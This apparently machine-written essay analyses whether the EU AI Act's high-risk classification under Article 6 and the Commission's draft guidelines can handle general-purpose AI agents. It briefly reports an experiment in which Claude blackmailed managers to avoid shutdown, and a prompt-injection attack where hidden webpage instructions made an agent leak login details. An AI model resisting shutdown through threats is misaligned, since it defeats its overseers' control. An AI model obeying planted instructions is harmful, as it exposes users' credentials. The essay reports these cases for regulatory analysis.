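# Can the EU AI Act's risk tiers classify general-purpose AI agents?

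## How does the Act decide that a system is high-risk, and where do agents fit?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties start in stages after that date and also apply to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there. Riskier systems carry more duties, and for most systems the risk depends on the use. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications will have many obligations, while one that sells a spam filter has almost none.

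AI agents are hard to place in such a scheme. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement, using tools such as a mail account or a web browser. Most agents run on a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and the same agent may book a flight or read through a stack of CVs, depending on what the user asks. The Act does not define an agent. Lawyers disagree about whether its categories can sort agents at all, and the disagreement centers on Article 6 and a few definitions behind it.

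### The tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of these bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. High-risk systems come next. Before selling one, a provider must show that it meets requirements, including ones on data quality and human oversight. The third level covers systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act has hardly any binding rules for the remaining systems, which make up the fourth level.

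*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that the Act has only three risk levels, rather than the four usually drawn as a pyramid, because "limited risk", the common label for the transparency tier, is not a distinct level. That seems right, since the transparency duties attach to a feature of a system, such as conversing with people or generating content, and a high-risk system can have that feature too. For example, the provider of a chatbot that interviews job candidates would have both sets of duties.

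Alongside the risk tiers, the Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the Council and the European Parliament added during negotiations. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. An agent usually includes both a system and a model, so, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*, several layers of the Act can apply to it at the same time.

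### Providers, deployers, models and systems

These layers apply to different people. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. An employer that buys an agent for its personnel department is therefore a deployer, but an employee who uses the same agent at home to plan a holiday is not. A firm that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

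A general-purpose AI model is a trained component that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. A general-purpose AI system is a product that is built on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. Article 6 classifies only systems, so a model on its own is never "high-risk" under the Act, however capable it is.

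The Act's definition of a general-purpose system is already in some tension with its risk tiers, because the definition depends on what a system can do, while the tier depends mostly on what someone intends it to do.

### Intended purpose

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends it, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for that purpose is the provider's instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. If the manual describes a modest tool but the advertising presents a recruitment engine, both descriptions count as evidence.

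Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make explicit that intended purpose and foreseeable misuse exclude each other. Article 6 does not mention foreseeable misuse, but once a system is high-risk, its provider has to manage the risks that such misuse creates.

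The Act gives so much weight to the maker's own description because the EU modelled its system of checks on product-safety law. Those checks happen before a product reaches any customer, when nobody yet knows what customers will do with it, so they rely on the maker's stated purpose. The assessor uses that purpose to decide which dangers to look for and what counts as working properly. For example, a manufacturer has to show that a baby can safely chew a plastic ring if it sells the ring as a teething toy, but not if it sells the same ring as a curtain fitting.

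The Act adopts this logic almost word for word. Article 3(18) defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an assessor can't measure performance without a purpose. Changing the purpose for which a system was assessed counts as a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23). The stated purpose also helps determine who is responsible, because a business that makes someone else's system high-risk by repurposing it takes on the provider's duties.

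EU legislators do not always rely on stated purpose alone, though. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and added its newest prohibition. A provider may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden images. Nor may a provider sell one whose design, training or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. This test covers capability and foreseeable use as well as intention, but it applies only to this ban, and the legislators added nothing like it to Article 6.

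### Article 6, step by step

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page sets out the order of analysis. A provider first checks that the product is an AI system. This is rarely in doubt for an agent, because the definition covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The provider then states the system's intended purpose and checks whether it makes the system high-risk under either of the two routes on the Commission's *Article 6* page.

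**The product-safety route.** A system is high-risk under this route if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case.

The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software used solely for convenience or non-safety aspects of performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of Annex I that covers products regulated mainly by sectoral law. An agent that controls a medical device could qualify as high-risk by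 this route, but ordinary office software will not.

**The listed-use route.** Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice together with democratic processes. A system must be intended for one of the listed uses, not just be used in the same area. In an example on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements is not covered, because it is not intended for recruiting or selecting people.

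A system on the list can still escape. Article 6(3) exempts it where it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption is open where any one of these conditions holds:

- The provider intends the system for a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling job interviews.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, for example by polishing the language of a finished document.
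- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. An audit of past hiring for bias, on anonymised data, is the Commission's example.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission cites this point for a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database, although it describes the tool as performing a narrow procedural task, so the line between the two conditions is evidently not sharp.

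Despite these exceptions, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance or reliability. The Commission applies this rule to software that runs background checks on job applicants and sorts them by risk. The software is high-risk even though a human reviewer is formally part of the process.

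Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. A provider who relies on it must document the assessment before the system goes on the market, give it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept these duties. Gasiola and colleagues warn that letting providers and deployers measure risk themselves invites "risk hacking", in which a firm adjusts whatever is measurable until its system falls into a lower class. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption, which limits risk hacking in areas like recruitment, where the tool's purpose is usually to evaluate individuals.

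### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not yet bind anyone. Under Article 113, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through Annex I products. Legislators postponed the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's timeline, as of 21 October 2026, gives the same new dates and lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

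The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the transparency duties began a year later. A high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption may not last long for agents, because their makers tend to revise them often.

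### Agents under the existing definitions

The European Commission has addressed agents directly in one short text, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which says that they are not a separate category. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and it is an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The existing definitions of a system and a model therefore cover it, and the rules for both apply. The Commission says "typically" because "AI agent" has no legal definition and people use the term for different kinds of things.

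The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may require safeguards in an agent's design, and its transparency rules apply if the agent is meant to interact with people or generate content. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model carries systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Commission says only that if an agent is high-risk, its provider must meet the high-risk requirements. It also calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

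The word "agentic" entered the Act in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus added a list of codes for the kinds of AI that an outside assessment body is competent to examine. The last code is for emerging technologies without a code of their own, "including Agentic AI". The list doesn't define the term, and the code doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. So the position is roughly as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

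### One agent, two tasks

Suppose a software company builds an office agent on another firm's general-purpose model and sells it to an employer. The model's developer is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the system, and the employer is the deployer. The employer gives the agent access to email, files and personnel records. A manager tells the agent to summarise a meeting on Monday and to rank the applicants for a vacancy on Tuesday, without any change to the agent or its access.

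Tuesday's use is on the Annex III list. Point 4 of the annex, which the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes in its guidance for employers, covers recruitment and selection, in particular systems "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission gives a nearly identical example: a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores or a "top 5 candidates" list. The Commission treats the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The exemptions don't apply, because a ranking materially influences who gets the job and scoring people on their personal data will normally be profiling.

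Monday's use, summarizing a meeting, is not on the list. It involves none of the employment uses in point 4, which are selecting people for jobs, deciding promotions or dismissals, allocating work based on personal traits, and evaluating performance.

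## If an agent can do almost anything, what is its intended purpose?

The software company has to classify the office agent before selling it, according to the purpose the company intends. Under Article 6, that classification can't change from day to day with the agent's tasks. Suppose the company describes the agent as a tool for correspondence and meeting notes. The agent can still rank job applicants, and some customers will probably ask it to. The Act leaves it unclear whether the description alone keeps the agent out of the high-risk tier, or whether authorities may also consider what the agent can do and how customers use it.

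Article 3(12) can support either view. Because it relies on the provider's own materials, a careful description might be enough to keep an agent outside Annex III. But those materials include advertising, so an authority can check a convenient description against how the company markets the agent. The article doesn't say how to treat a description that names no particular use.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses from their acceptable-use policies to reduce their regulatory exposure. That summer, the Commission held a consultation that asked about intended purpose and "its interplay with general purpose AI systems", in questions reproduced in the reply from the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis (2025). A year later, *Evolving AI Systems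 under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, still listed general-purpose and agentic systems as a particular challenge because their purpose and risk class are harder to discern.

### The Commission's answer

The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on Article 6. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the delay was a large part of why the Digital Omnibus moved so quickly. The Commission published a draft on 19 May.

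In paragraphs 10 to 14 of the draft, on intended purpose, the European Commission asks providers to describe the system's functions and the uses they have in mind, "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope". If they intend the system for a variety of settings, they should describe those settings too. Providers make the assessment themselves, and the market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, supervise it.

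Paragraph 12 applies where a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission will then treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk, "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Any limits should be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

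So if the provider of a broad system says nothing about high-risk uses, that counts against the provider. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. Smith (2026) gave the same reading in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, two days after the draft came out.

The European Commission's draft is a compromise between the two views of Article 3(12). Authorities cannot classify an agent by its capabilities alone. In the part on Annex III, the Commission calls a listed use within the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant", so a system without one can't be high-risk under that annex. The listed use need not have happened yet, because the provider must assess the system before it reaches the market. But authorities may infer the purpose from nearly everything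 the provider publishes or signs, including contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which the Commission adds to the materials named in Article 3(12). They may also consider the agent's capabilities when deciding what a vague description covers. A careful usage policy can therefore help a provider only if its other materials are consistent with it.

### Three descriptions of the office agent

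Suppose the software company sells the agent "for any business task" and sets no limits. Ranking applicants is a business task that the agent can do, so the agent is high-risk under paragraph 12. It remains high-risk when it only summarises a meeting, and even if no customer ever uses it for hiring. The exemptions in Article 6(3) don't apply, because they require the provider to intend the agent for something limited, such as a narrow procedural task. This result is clear if the Commission has read the Act correctly.

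Now suppose the company keeps the slogan but adds a line to its terms of service that forbids every use in Annex III. If its website also shows a recruiter sorting CVs with the agent, the disclaimer is worthless, since this is exactly the situation that the Commission describes. The result is less certain if the marketing never mentions hiring. The company could argue that so general a slogan does not promote any use in particular. I would expect an authority to reject this

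 argument, because the Commission wants limits that are coherent across all materials, and the word "any" contradicts the limit in the terms of service. The agent is probably still high-risk.

In the most careful version, the manual, the website and the sales contracts all exclude Annex III uses and give concrete examples, such as ranking applicants or scoring borrowers. The exclusions must cover all eight areas, including ones that a maker of office software may not think of. For example, the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) points to the entry for systems intended to influence elections. Under the draft's wording, this version is not high-risk, because the limits are consistent and the intended purpose includes no listed use.

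That result is the doubtful one, because paragraph 12 gives no example of sufficient wording and doesn't settle whether wording is enough when the agent will still rank applicants on request. If the company sells a connector to recruitment software, an authority could find that its product positioning "effectively provides for" hiring, whatever the manual contains. In the draft, the Commission asks providers only to describe limits, but building them into the software, so that the agent refuses to score candidates, would put the company in a stronger position.

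Tuesday's task, ranking applicants, was an intended use under the first description but is at most reasonably foreseeable misuse under the careful version. Only providers of high-risk systems have to manage the risks of such misuse, so a successful exclusion also frees the company from that duty. An employer that uses the agent to rank applicants anyway may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. But the agent may be identical in all three versions, and if so, its design would protect a rejected applicant no better.

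### Several agents working together

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk tier by dividing the work among several agents. One agent could extract work histories from CVs, another could compare them with the job description, and a third could rank the results. Taken alone, some of these tasks look narrow enough for an exemption.

The European Commission closes this route in paragraph 75 of the draft. It treats several AI systems as a single system when they form a larger one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It does the same for agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision. An agent that books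 rooms for interviews after a recruiter has chosen the candidates would probably keep the exemption.

Paragraph 90 is stricter. It removes the exemption from a system that forms part of a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision in a high-risk use, or that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". The second alternative has no condition about influence or purpose. Read literally, it would make the room-booking agent high-risk merely because it works alongside other agents. The Commission probably didn't mean this. Paragraph 90 refers to paragraph 72, which is about the term "natural persons", but the reference makes sense only if it was meant for paragraph 75, which contains the missing condition.

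Business groups dislike both paragraphs. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (2026) points out that companies now combine agents from different vendors with open-source components and rule-based tools, and that "material influence" is too vague to show where one system ends. It also argues that authorities should not presume agents to be high-risk when they only move information or coordinate workflows and people make the final decisions, as is the case for many agents. The first point is good, but the second fits badly with the rest of the draft, because the Commission holds that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. A provider can use human involvement only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

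The chamber would also like classification to consider a system's level of autonomy, with separate definitions for assistive tools and systems that decide by themselves. That would suit agents better than a test that ignores autonomy, but it would be hard to achieve through guidelines because Article 6 contains no such criterion.

### The objection to paragraph 12

The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned. In *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, Borak (2026) reported that business groups feared the draft would put too many systems, including general-purpose AI, in the high-risk tier.

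The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, put this most strongly. Its 15 July reply, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), argues that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 of the draft guidelines together "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". BSA argues that providers often can't see or control what customers do with such a system, so a customer who chooses a high-risk use should be responsible for it. It asks the Commission for clear examples of contracts and documentation that limit high-risk uses "consistently" enough. It also wants a system to stay out of the high-risk tier if the provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses.

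Granting that last request would undo most of paragraph 12, because a company can truthfully state that it did not design its agent specifically for recruitment and still sell the agent to recruiters.

BSA developed the argument in September in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), which contends that the draft guidelines make a general-purpose system high-risk unless its provider prevents every foreseeable high-risk use. No provider can technically do that, so the draft ends up classifying systems by their capability rather than their purpose. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" uses.

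This overstates what the Commission wrote. Paragraph 12 begins with how the provider presents the system, and it calls for consistent limits or exclusions, not technical prevention. Deleting the disputed sentence might even backfire, because it is the only part of the paragraph that mentions what a system can do. A provider whose broadly advertised agent is incapable of some listed use could rely on that sentence.

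BSA has a better argument, based on the structure of the Act. Article 25 expressly provides for a general-purpose system that is not high-risk until someone changes its intended purpose, so legislators evidently expected such systems to exist. Under paragraph 12 they still can, but only if the provider has excluded the high-risk uses or otherwise limited the system. This makes the category smaller than the Act's definition suggests, which doesn't mention exclusions.

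The German chamber also points out that reasonably foreseeable misuse lies outside the intended purpose, yet under paragraph 12 the foreseeability of a use helps to bring it inside. The two can be reconciled if foreseeable uses count as part of the intended purpose until the provider consistently rules them out. The Commission does not say this explicitly but should, because otherwise a provider can't tell which foreseeable uses are part of the intended purpose and which are misuse.

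### The case for the rule

The second description of the office agent shows the reason for paragraph 12. Without the rule, a company could earn money from an agent that does everything, including hiring, and avoid the high-risk duties with one line that few customers read. A company that openly sold a recruitment tool would bear the full cost of compliance while competing with an agent that did the same job without that cost. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the Commission's approach.

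Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, defends the paragraph at greater length. Dantas sits on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission technical advice, and calls the industry argument a straw man. Dantas argues that a system is high-risk because its provider sells it as able to do anything without genuinely excluding the high-risk uses, not because it is capable. Providers can comply for the high-risk parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that excludes those uses. Dantas adds that providers have already trained their models to refuse to give bomb-making instructions, so they can't claim to be unable to constrain the models.

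The comparison with bombs is limited because a request to compare five CVs may come from a recruiter, or from a student who wants to know which draft of her own CV reads best. To refuse the recruiter and help the student, the agent needs each person's reason for asking, which people can leave out or lie about. Dantas also expects more than the Commission does, since paragraph 12 is about how providers describe limits. Still, BSA's claim that no provider can block every high-risk use doesn't justify letting providers advertise those uses or excusing them from writing clear exclusions.

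Industry is also divided on this. ACT, an association of small software developers, relies on paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). Its members often build a narrow tool on another company's general-purpose model. ACT asks the Commission to confirm that clear and consistent limits keep such a tool out of the high-risk tier, whatever the underlying model can do. That seems a fair reading of the draft. Paragraph 12 burdens companies that sell one function much less than companies that promote their agent as able to do everything.

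Some civil society groups think the draft is too lenient in other places. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, found several of the exclusions from Annex III too generous. CDT Europe also wants more attention to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output even when they formally make the final decision. For general-purpose AI, it asks the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes the intended purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities.

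The most useful request in these responses is for practical guidance on limits. BSA wants examples of sufficient limits, ACT wants practical guidance on documenting them, and the German chamber wants sample wording, a checklist and a template for self-assessment. With a few worked examples, the Commission could largely settle the case in the third description of the office agent while keeping the rule. In particular, it would need to state whether a provider that has excluded hiring in all its materials must also stop the agent from doing it.

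### Still a draft

The European Commission states in paragraph 6 that the guidelines will not be binding even when they are final, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines will still matter in practice. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need written reasons.

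Secure Privacy also reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. As of early December, no final version appears to have come out. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which already includes the transparency guidelines of 20 July, lists the high-risk guidelines as a draft. BSA and the European Partnership for Democracy were also still treating them as a draft in September. Nobody outside the Commission can yet know whether the final version will keep paragraph 12 as worded in May.

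If it does, a provider could still challenge it in court, and BSA's complaint that the Commission is changing the Act through "secondary guidance" would become a legal argument. The Act lets the Commission add uses to Annex III and amend the exemptions in Article 6(3) by delegated act, which is binding, but it doesn't let the Commission replace intended purpose with capability. The Commission's lawyers would therefore have to defend paragraph 12 as an interpretation of Article 3(12), by arguing that a company that offers an agent for any task also intends it for the listed tasks. That is a natural reading when a provider offers its agent for "any business task", but it would be harder to defend against a provider that merely said too little about what its agent is for.

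## Is there a deeper reason why the tiers cannot fit agents?

Clearer guidelines would not satisfy every critic. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) argues that the problem is the Act's basic method, which treats an AI system as a product whose risks the maker can identify before selling it. Faroldi directs a research centre on reasoning and norms at the University of Pavia and served on a working group for the voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models.

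The argument starts from Article 9, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify, evaluate and take measures against the risks of its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Faroldi says this can work only if the system has a stable purpose, its possible misuses are bounded, and someone can estimate how likely and severe the harms are. A sufficiently general agent meets none of these conditions. In Faroldi's view, better data and more careful testing would not help, because the failure follows from what a general agent is.

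### Purpose, misuse and harm

People buy a general agent because it does whatever they need. Its provider could truthfully state its purpose as "helping users", but no assessor can derive a list of dangers from that. Given a narrower purpose, such as handling correspondence, the assessor would at least know to look for misdirected mail and leaked attachments. But according to Faroldi, the narrower purpose misdescribes the agent, which will rank job applicants just as readily.

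The second half of this dilemma is weaker than it seems, because an intended purpose doesn't have to cover everything a product can do. A manufacturer can accurately describe a chair as being for sitting on, even though people also stand on chairs to change light bulbs. Standing on the chair is foreseeable misuse, and the manufacturer can test whether it tips over. A narrow purpose is therefore acceptable if the provider can deal with the other uses as misuse, and much of Faroldi's argument depends on whether providers can do this.

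Faroldi thinks developers cannot foresee everything an agent might do. People can misuse a coffee machine in only a few ways, which its maker can list, but an agent can combine actions into sequences that no developer anticipated, including some that it finds by itself. Faroldi cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe. Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a simulated company's email and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

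Nobody in that experiment misused the agent in the sense of Article 3(13). The blackmail would probably count as a risk of the intended use, and the provider of an office assistant would have had to anticipate it.

The Act doesn't require a complete list of possible misuses, though. A provider has to examine only reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Article 9(3) further limits the duty to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. A provider can therefore fulfil the duty even if the possible misuses are endless, but can still miss the worst outcomes. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise Article 9 for this, arguing that it deals poorly with harms that emerge in use and that the provider did not foresee.

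Faroldi's remaining premise is about estimating harm. When an agent sends an email, changes a file or starts a payment, it also changes the situation in which it next acts. The probabilities that a provider measured before the sale may no longer hold, and the severity of an error depends partly on what the agent has already done. This is a real difficulty for agents that run for weeks with many permissions, but it matters much less for an agent that drafts a reply and waits for someone to press "send".

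### Can anyone assign a tier?

All three of Faroldi's conditions concern the Article 9 assessment, which a provider must carry out only if the system is already high-risk under Article 6. A provider can therefore know which tier an agent belongs to without being able to carry out the assessment that the tier requires. Only Faroldi's premise about purpose bears on the choice of tier, and a vague purpose does not prevent classification, because it usually makes the agent high-risk under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines.

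Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, go further and argue that classification depends on an agent's field of use, not on its architecture. Most agents have the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. The authors sort them into nine categories by what they do, and the results differ widely:

- A recruitment agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk under point 4 of Annex III.
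- A clinical agent that suggests diagnoses is high-risk by the product-safety route if its intended purpose makes it a medical device.
- A personal assistant that drafts replies, books travel and summarises documents has only the transparency duties of Article 50.

Some categories of agents span more than one risk tier. For example, an accounting agent that checks invoices against purchase orders is not high-risk, but one that assesses people's creditworthiness is.

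Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to first make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it affects. Smith, a co-author, shortens this to "Inventory first, classify second" in a summary also titled *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

This is good advice for a provider, but it is not quite the test in Article 6, which depends on what the provider intends. An inventory records what an agent can do and to whom, so it is more useful for checking whether the stated purpose is credible.

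The nine categories also work best for agents built for one field, and the office agent fits several of them. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that a provider of a general-purpose platform faces a "classification dilemma" because it can't predict what customers will do. They say it should either restrict the platform's purpose, by contract and technical means, or design for the most demanding tier it can foresee. This resembles Faroldi's dilemma about purpose, but here the provider is making a business decision, and either choice puts the agent in a tier.

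It is less clear whether the tier matches the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers agents in principle, but they see a problem of "regulatory fit". They say the Act assumes that a system has clear limits when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible have clearly separate roles. They call this approach artifact-centric because it regulates models and systems as separate technical objects. An agent's risks depend just as much on its surroundings, tools and permissions.

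Suppose the software company sells the office agent for meeting notes and properly excludes every use in Annex III. The employer then gives the agent access to all the staff's mailboxes, with permission to send and delete messages. The danger to employees' privacy is now much greater, but the agent's intended purpose and tier stay the same. Any law that classifies products before sale will miss some later changes, including changes to ordinary software, but the problem is bigger for agents because customers can add tools and permissions in minutes.

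Agents also make the Act's roles harder to separate. The businesses that run the databases and online services an agent calls on are usually neither providers nor deployers under the Act. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with its suppliers. Nannini and colleagues point out that this is impossible if the agent, while running, picks a tool from a supplier the provider has never heard of.

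### Can the provider carry out the assessment?

Gardhouse and colleagues use the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance. Its tier is easy to determine, because Annex III covers access to essential public benefits. Article 15 is harder to apply. It requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metric in the instructions for use. But an official who weighs efficiency, fairness and local priorities may have several defensible ways to distribute the same flats. Without a single correct answer, the provider has nothing to measure accuracy against. The Act's consistency requirement doesn't help much, because assessors usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

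The problem in this example also arises with systems that aren't agents. A simple points formula for allocating flats would have no correct answer either, and Gardhouse and colleagues cite legal commentators who make a similar criticism that applies to AI systems in general.

A better example for agents is running a business, where profit is a clear measure of success. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine business in its offices, and at first the agent lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Months later, with better models and oversight tools, it did much better there. But when the *Wall Street Journal* tried the same system at its headquarters, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Good results in one office were a poor guide to results in the next, where different people were trying to talk the agent into bargains.

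Providers can't feasibly test every case in advance. Nannini and colleagues calculate that an agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* paths, so ten tools and ten steps allow up to ten billion. A provider doesn't need to test them all, and the draft standards don't require identical behaviour on every run. But the provider must show that the variation stays within the limits it assessed, which Nannini and colleagues call an unsolved engineering problem for agents with many tools.

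The problem gets worse when behaviour changes after the sale, which Nannini and colleagues call drift. They accept that an agent may choose from a documented set of tools or look up new documents, if its provider foresaw, tested and documented this. If the agent updates its own model from customers' data, that may be a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. The hardest case is gradual change that nobody planned, for example when memories from earlier sessions alter how an agent works, or when it finds new ways to combine its tools. The provider then cannot identify a single event that made it a different system.

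*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) examines the same difficulty for high-risk systems in general. In one case, a provider retrains a hospital's triage system overnight for about a month and insists it is still the same system, while many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. Ferrario bases identity partly on a system's intended function and recommends more precise, testable statements of purpose. This supports Faroldi's point about broad purposes. If an agent's purpose is to help users with anything, it can change a great deal without departing from that purpose.

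Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider that can't tell whether an agent is still within the assessed limits can't demonstrate adequate logging, human oversight, accuracy or robustness. Nannini and colleagues wrote before the postponement, so their conclusion now applies to requirements that take effect in December 2027. Even then, agents already on the market may keep their exemption for a while, because drift through memory alone may not count as a significant change of design.

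This is a large concession, but the position still differs from Faroldi's. Faroldi thinks the requirement makes no sense for general agents, whereas Nannini and colleagues think it makes sense and that agents that fail it should stay off the market. They suggest that drift could be traced by taking regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, and by continuously comparing its behaviour with its behaviour at the time of the assessment. They admit that suitable methods for evaluating systems of several agents have not yet been published. If providers develop such methods, much of the difficulty will prove to have been technical, but if years of work produce nothing reliable, Faroldi's explanation will look more plausible.

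### Agents in closed settings

Faroldi concedes that providers can assess an agent in a sufficiently closed setting, such as a coding agent confined to an isolated test environment or a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol. Risk is then a property of the agent and its environment together. Faroldi proposes two ways to measure it. One is to compare the agent's performance with the best possible in that setting. The other is to list the constraints the agent must respect and add up the possible violations, weighted by probability.

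For example, the software company could sell a version of its agent that only schedules interviews and has access to one calendar and one invitation template. Its constraints might be that it never opens an applicant's file and never sends any text other than the template. The company could run thousands of simulated bookings and count the violations. This ordinary product testing would fit Article 9 well.

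So the obstacle is the open setting, not the fact that the system is an agent. A recruitment agent with a fixed set of tools may be high-risk and still possible to assess. The argument applies most strongly to an agent that is high-risk because its provider offers it for any task, since the provider would have to assess its use in all eight areas of Annex III. Most such providers will probably narrow the product or exclude the listed uses. Restricting agents to settings narrow enough to assess is one of the two options Faroldi offers regulators, and the existing rules already push providers to do this.

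They do so imperfectly. Few useful settings are completely closed, because agents read text written by strangers. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a webpage caused an agent to send its user's login details to an outside server. A job applicant could hide instructions in a CV in the same way. A provider that successfully excludes the high-risk uses in writing also avoids the assessment, even though the agent's setting is no more closed than before.

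### What the critics would change

Faroldi wants a separate method of risk assessment for agents, based on the probability that an agent violates specified constraints over a whole sequence of actions. The EU's AI Office should first commission a study that tests whether providers can apply Article 9 to agents already on the market, because Faroldi's dispute with Nannini and colleagues is partly about facts that nobody has collected.

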